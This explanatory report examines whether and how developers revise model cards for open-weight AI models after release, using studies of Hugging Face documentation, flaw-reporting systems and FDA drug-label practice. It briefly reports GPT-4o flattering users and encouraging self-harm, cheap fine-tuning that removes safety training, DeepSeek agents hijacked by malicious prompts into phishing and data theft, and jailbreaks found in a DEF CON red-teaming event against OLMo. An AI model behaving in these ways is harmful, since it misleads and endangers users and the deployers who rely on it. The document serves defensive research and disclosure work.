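# Updating risk disclosures for released open-weight AI models, and whether the warnings work

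## Open-weight models, model cards and risks found after release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer (the person or organisation that trained and released the model) normally publishes a model card with it, which is a document describing the model's uses, test results, limits and risks. A risk disclosure is any published statement of a model's known hazards or limits, and for open-weight models it usually takes the form of a model card.

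A model card that was accurate at release can become misleading as people learn more about the model, even though the released parameters have not changed. Researchers find ways to get more out of the model, deployers use it in settings nobody tested, and some users remove its safety training. Drug makers face a comparable problem and revise the labels of drugs already on sale, and software companies issue security notices for programs their customers have already installed. The practice is much less settled for AI models. It is unclear whether anybody should have to revise a model card after release. Whether a revised card makes any difference to the people who run the model is a separate question.

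### Weights and their release

A model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer runs the model through many examples and adjusts the weights to meet some objective. Many developers keep the weights private and let users reach the model only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. In a 2024 report on open models, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described three consequences of publishing the weights. Outsiders can customise the model beyond what the developer planned. The developer can no longer control or see what users do. And users can run the model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, which suits hospitals and banks but also makes misuse harder to monitor.

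"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though people often use the two interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places models on a scale that runs from fully closed, through chatbot and API access, to the release of weights, data and code without restrictions on use. Most publicly released models fall between these extremes because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Without that information, an outsider who discovers a flaw can use the weights to reproduce and measure it, but often cannot trace it to the data that caused it.

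By late 2026 the leading open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Ergo, which Amazon (2026) had released two days earlier for software engineering and office automation, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

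The estimated lag between open and closed models is a little longer for offensive computer security, where much of the concern lies. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests on different models, so their figures do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

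Open-weight models are also widely used. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. In August 2026, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Requests like these go to copies that someone else hosts, so many people who depend on an open-weight model have never visited the page where its model card is posted.

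### From developer to deployer

A developer releases a model by uploading it to a repository, a page that stores the files for others to download, most often on the platform Hugging Face. Some people run the downloaded model unaltered, while others make a derivative, a new model built from the old one. They may fine-tune the model (train it further on additional data), merge it with another model, attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights), or quantize it (store the weights as less precise numbers so that the model fits on cheaper hardware). Many then upload the result to their own repository, where others can download and modify it in turn. The deployer is whoever runs a model in a product, service or internal system. A clinic's software supplier might well be running a quantized copy of a stranger's fine-tune, and the original developer would have no way of knowing that the supplier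 exists.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that these chains often cross several jurisdictions, that any party along the way can introduce harmful behaviour, and that their length makes it hard to determine who is accountable. Flaws in the original model also pass down the chain. When a large share of applications depend on a few base models, one unresolved weakness can cause many related failures at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the accident risks of open release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, so at least one large open-weight developer has publicly acknowledged this risk.

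### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper by researchers mostly at Google, presented at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to a series of failures discovered only after release. Commercial face recognition systems, for instance, had made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and what documentation existed gave users little help in judging whether a system suited their purpose. They proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

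One of Mitchell and colleagues' two worked examples is a card for a classifier that scores how toxic a written comment is. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The team behind the classifier had largely corrected this by version 5, and the card showed results for both versions. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a card should be "updated with each new model release". This rule works for a hosted service, whose operator can retire version 1 when version 5 is ready. But when people have downloaded the weights, version 1 remains in use, and the rule does not cover what to do when someone learns something new about an unchanged model. The paper also acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, which updates cannot fix, so it recommends outside audits and adversarial testing as well.

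On Hugging Face, the card is now a text file, README.md, stored in the repository with the weights. *Model Cards*, the platform's documentation, describes an edit button on the model's page that opens the file for changes. It also describes a base_model field, where the maker of a derivative can name the parent model, and a new_version field, which puts a link to a successor on the old model's page. There is no field for a hazard discovered in the existing version, so a developer who wants to announce one has to write it into the text.

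### Why the developer can edit the card and not the copies

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025, one closed and one with open weights. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Because every request passed through OpenAI's servers, the change took effect for every user. In August, the company released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were soon downloading it more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have withdrawn the files from its repository and published a corrected model. But the copies already downloaded would have kept working as before, with whatever version of the model card came with them.

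Withdrawing a model can still reduce access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when a hosting platform removes a model, many casual users can no longer find it, although a motivated user can still obtain a copy stored or posted elsewhere. NTIA adds that large models usually run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests are more effective than on private computers. But the French company Mistral AI once released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that could be asked to stop sharing it. Developers also can't force a fix onto copies that others already hold. They can offer one, but Tse and colleagues observe that it helps only if downstream developers adopt it. Tse and colleagues also note that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse an open release.

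*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility justifies more work before release. That seems right, but it also makes information after release more valuable, because telling people what it has learned is one of the few useful things a developer can still do once it can neither recall nor monitor the model.

### How known risk changes while the weights stay the same

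A model's risk findings can become outdated as testers get better at drawing out its capabilities. Scoring a model's answers to test questions gives only a lower bound on how dangerous it can be, since a better prompt or further training may bring out more. OpenAI tried to allow for this before releasing gpt-oss-120b by training versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and computer security. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even these versions did not reach the level the company calls "High" capability. Few developers test this thoroughly, but the result only describes what one laboratory could extract with the methods of August 2025, and better methods could overturn it without any change to the weights. According to the card, another open model also already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. That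 comparison will become outdated too, but an updated disclosure need not always carry a stronger warning, because an old model probably adds less to the total danger as the alternatives become more capable.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the same 2024 report, cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Fine-tuning can also add capabilities that the developer left out. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre concluded that a developer's decision to withhold dangerous capabilities is "far from final". The case shows how quickly a model can be modified,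 but the centre did not describe any resulting harm. Deployers may also weaken safeguards without noticing, for example when a company trains a model on its own customer records, because Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals.

New tools and uses can change the risk even if the model itself stays the same. A language model that only writes text can do less harm than the same model with a web browser and permission to run commands. A developer may have filtered hazardous material out of the training data, but connecting the model to a searchable library can undo that precaution, because the model can still use such material when it is supplied with a request. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever tool use or agent capabilities change materially. With open weights, the deployer often makes that change,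 and the developer can't see it.

Incidents also show what people actually do with a model. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, a pattern investigators established from real cases. Open-weight developers have to rely on others to tell them about abuse, whereas the operator of a closed model can look for it in its own records.

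The remaining new findings come from outside evaluators, whose work is easier when the weights are open. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 was released, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it together. According to The Decoder, they found that it was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with them, both of which a deployer would want to know.

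These sources of change call for different revisions. Results from a better test or an outside evaluation are relevant to everyone who uses the original model, and its developer can add them to the card. Fine-tuning and new tools change the system that a particular deployer runs. The original card can give only general cautions about such changes, so specific warnings would have to come from whoever made the derivative or connected the tools.

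### From a finding to a fall in harm

For a revised disclosure to prevent harm, all of the following have to happen:

1. Someone finds a risk that the existing disclosure omits or understates.
2. Someone with control of the disclosure revises the text.
3. Notice of the revision reaches the people who run the model or its derivatives.
4. Those people read it and understand it.
5. They act, for example by adding a filter, restricting a use or changing models.
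6. Harm falls as a result.

Losses at each step multiply. If, for example, notice reaches half of a model's deployers, half of those read it, and half of the readers act, then only one deployer in eight has done anything. The third step is a weak point for open weights. Users see an edited model card only if they go and look at it (a "pull" notice). A developer can send a "push" notice directly to known users, but may have no list of them if the model has spread by free download. Success at the fifth step does not guarantee success at the sixth, because a deployer can switch to a model with the same fault or take a precaution that does not work. A warning also will not stop people who run a model intending harm, and can help only those who defend against them.

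Whether disclosures should be revised and whether they work are separate questions. Correcting a model card could be worthwhile even if hardly any existing deployers noticed, because new users keep arriving at the repository, auditors and regulators also read cards, and editing a text file takes little work once someone has established the finding. Conversely, developers could faithfully obey a duty to revise and still achieve nothing if the notices went unread or readers had no practical remedy. If deployers respond weakly to warnings, known errors in the card are still worth correcting, but developers have good reason not to release a model on the assumption that a later warning can make up for a danger missed beforehand.

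## What model cards say about risk and how new findings get into them

Most popular open-weight models have a model card with some safety information, but few have an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields, 425 (85%) had an explicit licence, and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

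Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords the cards contained. The developer was a much better predictor. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these keywords, while cards for Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained few. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it.

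Within this group, the models with the most users don't have the best cards. They probably would if users were pressing developers for better risk information, so it seems unwise to expect popularity alone to keep a card up to date.

### What a keyword search can miss

Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching the cards for words from a list based on the generative AI risk categories of NIST, the US standards agency. They found words about information security in the cards for 288 models, words about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards for 256, and words about harmful bias for 183. A match does not show whether the developer tested for a hazard or only mentioned it in passing.

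In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues measured how often this kind of search goes wrong. They searched the cards of 1,869 popular Hugging Face models for words related to ethics, then read 243 of the cards that matched. They found no relevant content in 88 of them (36.2%). The word "disclaimer" caused many of the errors, because Hugging Face staff had written some of the cards and added a standard disclaimer saying so. "Private" caused others by matching phrases such as "private dataset". After dropping both words, Gao and colleagues read 121 documents that the search had rejected and found only two that belonged in the sample. The two teams used different word lists, so the 36.2% can't be applied to the top 500. But it suggests that keyword searches overcount more than they undercount, and that 75.2% is best read as an upper estimate.

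Even genuine safety text may be of little use. Chae and colleagues criticize warnings that a model "may generate harmful content" with no account of how it was tested, what failures were seen or under what conditions the safeguards broke down. Developers also rarely disclose which other models shaped theirs, for example by generating its training data. If someone discovers a flaw in one of those older models after the newer one is released, deployers of the newer model have no way of knowing that they should check for it too.

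OpenAI's card for gpt-oss, dated 5 August 2025, shows how much a developer can disclose on the day of release. The company reported the results of its own attempts to make the larger model dangerous. It warned that attackers could fine-tune the models to get around their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. It also said that businesses might need extra safeguards to match those built into its hosted products. It called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would be building the systems. These warnings cover fine-tuning and missing safeguards in general, so they should stay true as new attacks appear, but OpenAI would have to revise the card to include which attacks have started working and which filters stop them.

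### Cards across the whole platform

The top 500 are a small and unusually well-documented part of Hugging Face. Among the nearly two million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% had a card. The median card was about 238 words, and the shortest was 11 characters. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that Hugging Face does not check a card's content when someone publishes a model.

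*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 model cards on the platform in October 2022. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations, while 74.3% had one on training. Cards for the 100 most-downloaded models were more likely to have a limitations section (39.0%), although popularity made no difference within the top 500 of 2026. Of the limitations sections in the top 100, 89.2% included a disclaimer, typically that the model was not meant for production or for some sensitive use.

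The increase from 17.4% to 75.2% doesn't show progress, because the two studies measured different things. Liang and colleagues looked for a limitations section in every card, including those of hobby projects, while Chae and colleagues looked for safety words anywhere in the cards of the most popular models.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, examined how much the risk sections of model cards contained. In July 2024 Hugging Face had 461,181 cards, and 64,116 of them (14%) had a section on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or something similar. Developers had written nothing of substance in 54,448 of those sections, usually because they had left the default template's request for risk details unanswered. That left 9,668 cards that described actual risks, about 2% of all cards on the platform.

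The 2% also repeated one another heavily. They mentioned risks 37,401 times, but only 2,863 distinct risks remained after Rao and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates. Many of those were vague enough to fit almost any model, such as "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". Of the original 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact copies. Some copying is appropriate, because a derivative may well share its parent's weaknesses and ought to repeat the warning. The share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024, which Rao and colleagues tentatively attribute to the growing number of derivatives.

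Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, reached a similar figure with a different method. Starting from about 700,000 repositories in June 2024, they found risk documentation written by the developer in 2.2% of the projects that were ready to use. Developers who reported test results were more likely to document risks. Among 789 models entered on a popular leaderboard, however, higher-scoring models were less likely to have risk documentation, even though they need it more if more capable models can do more harm.

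### Stated risks and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues also compared the risks in model cards with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. They used a language model to sort the risks and incidents into the same seven categories and checked samples by hand.

| Type of risk | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
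| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers mostly write about bias and technical failure, which account for half of the incidents. The large gap between the risks they describe and the incidents is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, including a case in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The catalogue's entry for one video model was "outputs realistic faces", which does not make the risk of fraud obvious.

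The comparison is loose, because the incidents involve every kind of AI, including closed services and a warehouse robot, and journalists do not cover all harms equally. It does not prove that any particular card left out a hazard that later caused harm, but it suggests that revisions would add the most on misuse. A developer can measure bias and error rates before release, but misuse depends on what other people decide to do with the model, so much of the evidence for it can only arrive afterwards.

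### How often cards change

Developers seem to revise README files infrequently after first uploading them. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) covers 380,000 models on Hugging Face and more than 2.5 million commits (saved sets of changes) up to November 2023. README.md was the second most frequently edited file, but its 224,789 edits amount to fewer than one per model. That count probably includes first uploads, because .gitattributes, a housekeeping file normally created with a new repository, had almost the same number of edits as there were models. If so, few of the README edits were later revisions. An earlier study, *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), found that a few models received extensive updates and most showed little activity, although the average number of commits was rising slightly.

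Changes to model cards are more common between one version of a model and the next. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) compared the cards of pairs of language models whose names marked them as versions of the same model. The text differed in 71% of pairs of major versions (such as v1 and v2) and 80% of pairs of minor versions (such as v1.1 and v1.2).

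Neither figure is evidence of new warnings. Where the weights had also changed, Ajibode and colleagues read the documents and sorted the differences into nine categories: configuration, architecture, licence, performance, dataset, training library, energy use, performance metrics and "other". None of the nine is for risks or limitations. For one pair of models, the only difference between the README files was the model's name. Many developers also give each version its own repository, so writing a new card for v2 leaves the v1 card unchanged.

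The edit counts have a similar weakness. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* excludes the text of README edits from its analysis, partly because including it would have overwhelmed the language model that classified the commits. One example of a documentation change in the paper is a citation added to the card for Dolly, a Databricks model, which counts as much in the totals as a new warning about dangerous output would.

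No published study appears to have separated safety edits to model cards from other edits, so there is no good estimate of how many cards have gained a warning after release. The records for such a study exist because Hugging Face normally keeps a dated history of each file. Researchers would need to choose models whose weights had not changed, compare successive versions of each card, and read the added text to decide whether it described a hazard. They could then measure the time between a finding becoming public and the warning appearing on the card.

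Research on disclosure after release has concentrated on hosted models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that offer models through an API on how well they document later changes. The companies averaged 44% of the available points, and none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model behind the API was the one described in its safety documents. The paper excluded open-weight releases with no hosted API because silent updates happen only to hosted models. Its scorecard would therefore not detect a model card that had become outdated while the weights stayed the same.

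### From an outside finding to an edited card

An outsider who discovers a problem can suggest a change to the model card, but the repository's owner decides whether to make it. The discoverer first reports the problem to someone responsible for the model. That person or team sets aside reports that do not merit a closer look (triage), then judges whether the rest prove the card wrong or incomplete (adjudication). If they do, somebody edits the text. Security researchers have long followed a similar procedure for software vulnerabilities. In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a version for AI, called coordinated flaw disclosure, which covers any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, including failures that involve no attacker.

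*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public trial of the idea. In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, put its open language model OLMo up for testing at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

People can show that a model departs from its stated purpose only if it has one, so the organisers first wrote a new card for OLMo. It combined the model's benchmark results with a description of what the model was for, and its claims were deliberately too ambitious. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, while a companion filter called WildGuard kept out the harmful ones. These claims gave participants a great deal to disprove, whereas a card with only an unanswered template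 has no claims to test.

Most participants tested the model through a web interface from the security company Dreadnode. The system logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not run many attempts and report only the model's failures. Each participant then wrote an argument that the evidence contradicted the card and submitted it through Bugcrowd, a platform on which companies pay outsiders for finding security holes. A panel of staff from the Allen Institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports on three criteria: significance (whether the problem was important), evidence (whether the data supported the claim) and consistency (whether the behaviour contradicted the documentation).

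McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The panel could not do 200 full reviews, so it began with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. It returned most reports to their authors at the first stage because the problem was not significant enough. The most common reason for rejection was that the author had demonstrated a known kind of failure once, without showing that it was systematic.

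A language model's answers vary, and its developer expects some of them to be wrong. Suppose a card states that a filter blocks 98% of harmful requests. One harmful request getting past the filter does not contradict the card, which already allows for two in every hundred. But if requests written as poems get through 60 times in a hundred, the card is wrong about a whole class of requests, and deployers need to know. McGregor and colleagues raise the same problem with two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. A single example cannot show whether such inventions are the expected result of a known error rate or a sign of a deeper fault that calls for its own warning.

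Many of the hackers came from software security, where one working attack is normally enough to prove a vulnerability, and the panel had to adjust its rules. On the first day it introduced a $50 payment for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic demonstration. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), so by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated first by the standard of proof and then by the loss of the $50 payments, but learned to build a systematic case and earned $2,350.

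The clearest example of a finding that changed the card came from a policy researcher. The card's broad statement of purpose seemed to cover legal advice, and the researcher showed that OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with mistakes and invented material. The panel edited the card to rule out that use. Other Allen Institute documentation had already disclaimed legal advice, but participants had not seen it, so the edit fixed an inconsistency between two documents as well as recording a new hazard.

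A developer can start from "all common uses" and remove each one that somebody proves unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues call denylisting. This approach always depends on further reports to correct the list. Under allowlisting, the card names the uses that the developer supports and treats everything else as out of scope. McGregor and colleagues think the ideal is probably a mixture. They also advise developers who lack the expertise to judge reports in a field, such as medicine, to consider ruling that field out.

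While working through the reports, the panel realised that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse instead of blocking the answer, and OLMo did not always follow those instructions. Studying OLMo alone could not have revealed this problem. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe how the whole system performs, which is hard to do for open-weight models because each deployer assembles a different system.

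The trial shows that a developer can revise a card within two days of an outside finding, but the conditions were favourable. The developer had asked for reports, paid for them, brought in legal and other experts and coached participants face to face. McGregor and colleagues concede that the event would not have worked without that personal contact. They also believe that the edit makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake, but they did not measure what any user did afterwards.

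### Getting a report to the right people

Someone who discovers a flaw in an AI model usually has no panel to report it to and must first work out where to send the report. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects centrally, but there is no single place to send reports of AI flaws. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

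Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that reporting channels existed, or could not tell which one applied. Some channels accept only security vulnerabilities, while others are for incidents that have already caused harm. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields, while one of OpenAI's forms has seven. Most forms have no questions about details a developer needs to fix the problem, such as the exact version of the model and how the reporter accessed it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Few reporting systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material, even though a reporter may break the law just by possessing or submitting the evidence.

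The survey includes four channels run by model developers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each accepts reports only about that company's own systems, so none would take a finding about a Chinese model such as Qwen or Kimi. The survey includes no channels run by the Chinese companies behind many of the leading open-weight models, though they may have some that it did not cover.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built in response, is a single form that can supply information to many of the others. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question ends the submission and brings up guidance on the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and up to 30 are available for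 reporters who want to give more detail. The software then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, the software adds the relevant recipients to the list.

Hugging Face helped to develop FLARE-AI, which is promising for open-weight models because Hugging Face hosts so many of the cards that would need changing. So far, the evidence that the system works comes from sessions in which security researchers tried out early versions. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it produces more reports or quicker responses, and they leave the problem of flaws spreading through fine-tuning to future work. Once a report is delivered, the developer still decides whether the evidence is good enough, and can accept the report in full without changing the card.

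### A government evaluation and the developer's card

Governments also test open-weight models after release. In September 2025 CAISI, the American centre that later examined Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, evaluated several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they lagged behind American models in security, performance and cost, and that their security shortcomings might put application developers and consumers at risk.

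BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives figures specific enough for a deployer to use. Malicious prompts were 12 times as likely to hijack agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 as agents running on American models. In the simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. When the testers used jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A company that had given R1-0528 access to its email would have had good reason to reduce the model's permissions.

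This evidence appeared about four months after DeepSeek released R1-0528 in May 2025, too late for the original model card. The public file history on Hugging Face should show whether and when DeepSeek added the results. But no published study appears to have checked this, for DeepSeek or for open-weight developers in general, so the case gives no evidence either way about whether developers pass such findings on.

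DeepSeek might have left the results out because NIST presented the evaluation partly as a comparison between Chinese and American models and as a matter of US national security. A Chinese company is unlikely to reprint that verdict. But the hijacking result is useful to deployers in any country, and DeepSeek could report it, or rerun the test and publish its own figures, without accepting the rest of the evaluation. That is currently DeepSeek's decision, because it controls the model card and CAISI can only publish its findings elsewhere.

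## How drug regulators find new risks and change labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a manufacturer to change a prescription drug's label when it learns of a serious new risk, and the law sets deadlines for both the agency and the manufacturer. CAISI has no such power over model cards. The evidence for label changes comes from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval to detect and assess harms. Pharmacovigilance has had decades to develop, so it is a useful test of how much a duty to revise warnings depends on the institutions that support it.

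### Why trials miss rare and delayed harms

Before a drug goes on sale, its manufacturer typically tests it on a few thousand people at most, which is enough to measure common side effects but not rare ones. If a drug causes a certain reaction in one of every 10,000 people who take it, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no cases. The manufacturer would need to test about 30,000 people (roughly three divided by the risk) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even then, one case would prove little, because people who have never taken the drug may have the same reaction.

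Trials are also short, and a one-year trial cannot reveal a harm that takes five years to appear. Many trials exclude people with several illnesses, though doctors later prescribe the drug to them. New risks may come to light as more people use a drug under more varied conditions, according to FDA's *Certain Postapproval Requirements and Resources for ANDAs* (2026), a guide for makers of generic drugs, whose applications for approval are called ANDAs.

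A label change from November 2026 shows that even a large set of trials may reveal little about a rare risk. FDA (2026) announced that the makers of all GLP-1 drugs, diabetes and weight-loss medicines such as Ozempic and Wegovy, must warn of a potential increase in the risk of NAION, a rare condition that can permanently damage the sight in one eye. Individual trials had few cases or none, so FDA pooled 126 of them. According to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026), the pooled trials had 134,253 patients and 288,879 person-years of exposure (one person-year is one patient followed for one year), but only 15 probable cases.

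Ten of the 15 cases were among patients on a GLP-1 drug, a rate of 6.4 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 3.8 among the other patients. At the higher rate, a trial of average size for the set, about 2,300 person-years, had roughly an 86% chance of recording no cases. The pooled result is also weak evidence, because if the drugs had no effect on the eye, ten or more of the 15 cases would fall in the GLP-1 group by chance about a quarter of the time.

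### Turning reports into safety signals

Regulators therefore also collect spontaneous reports, in which doctors, pharmacists or patients describe harms they suspect a drug caused. In the United States, people can send these reports to MedWatch, FDA's reporting programme, or to the manufacturer. Manufacturers must also look for harms themselves. Even a company that only makes generic copies must have written procedures for collecting, evaluating and reporting harms, and must review the information it receives from any source, foreign or domestic, including unpublished scientific papers. It sends FDA a safety report every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. In a separate annual report, it summarises significant new information that might affect the label and describes what it intends to do in response.

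A safety signal is evidence suggesting a new or changed risk that merits investigation but is not yet confirmed. In a large database of reports, analysts look for signals by checking whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

The four letters are counts of reports, shown here with made-up numbers:

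| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

The reaction makes up 5% of the reports about this drug (20 of 400) and 1% of the reports about all other drugs (1,000 of 100,000), so the ratio is 5. This example would easily meet the criteria of a widely used screening rule that Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001. The rule flags a drug and reaction if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a standard statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

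The calculation uses numbers of reports and leaves out how many people took the drug, so a ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug makes the reaction five times as likely. Twenty reports amount to one for every 100,000 users if two million people took the drug, and one for every 1,000 if only 20,000 did, but the ratio is 5 in both cases. The number of reports can also differ from the number of cases, since many people never report a reaction and others report the same one twice.

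The ratio can also change without any change in anyone's health. If 200 of this drug's reports of mild nausea went missing, the reaction would make up 20 of the remaining 200 reports and the ratio would double to 10. If publicity about a different drug added 4,000 reports of the same reaction to the comparison group, the ratio would fall to about 1, and regulators could miss a real problem.

Even an accurate count would not show whether a drug caused the harm, because people take drugs when they are already ill. FDA had trouble interpreting the reports of NAION because diabetes, high blood pressure and sleep apnoea, which may all raise the risk of NAION, are common among people who take GLP-1 drugs.

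### Testing the GLP-1 signal

FDA began its review of the GLP-1 drugs after a hospital study appeared in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in July 2024. The study compared semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy, with other medicines. Among patients with type 2 diabetes, it found a hazard ratio for NAION of 4.28, meaning patients on semaglutide developed the condition at about four times the rate of the others. Among overweight patients, the ratio was 7.64, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.21 to 26.36. But the estimates were very imprecise, and all the patients had seen eye specialists at a single institution.

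The FDA thought the study had several limitations but was worth following up. Besides pooling the trials, it used Sentinel, a network of health-care data, to follow adults with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug or one of two alternatives between 2019 and 2024. Pharmacy Times reports a hazard ratio of 1.43 for GLP-1 drugs against one alternative, with a confidence interval that barely excluded 1 (no difference), and 1.19 against the other, with an interval that included 1. A review of animal data found no mechanism by which the drugs might cause the condition.

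The estimated risk was much smaller than in the first study, and FDA called the increase "potential", but it still required the warning. That seems reasonable, because the harm can be permanent and the advice places little burden on patients and doctors. The advice is that patients should immediately report any sudden loss of vision, and doctors should consider stopping the drug if NAION develops. Waiting for proof of cause would have left patients without this advice for even longer than the 28 months that passed between the study's publication and FDA's announcement.

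### How FDA requires a label change

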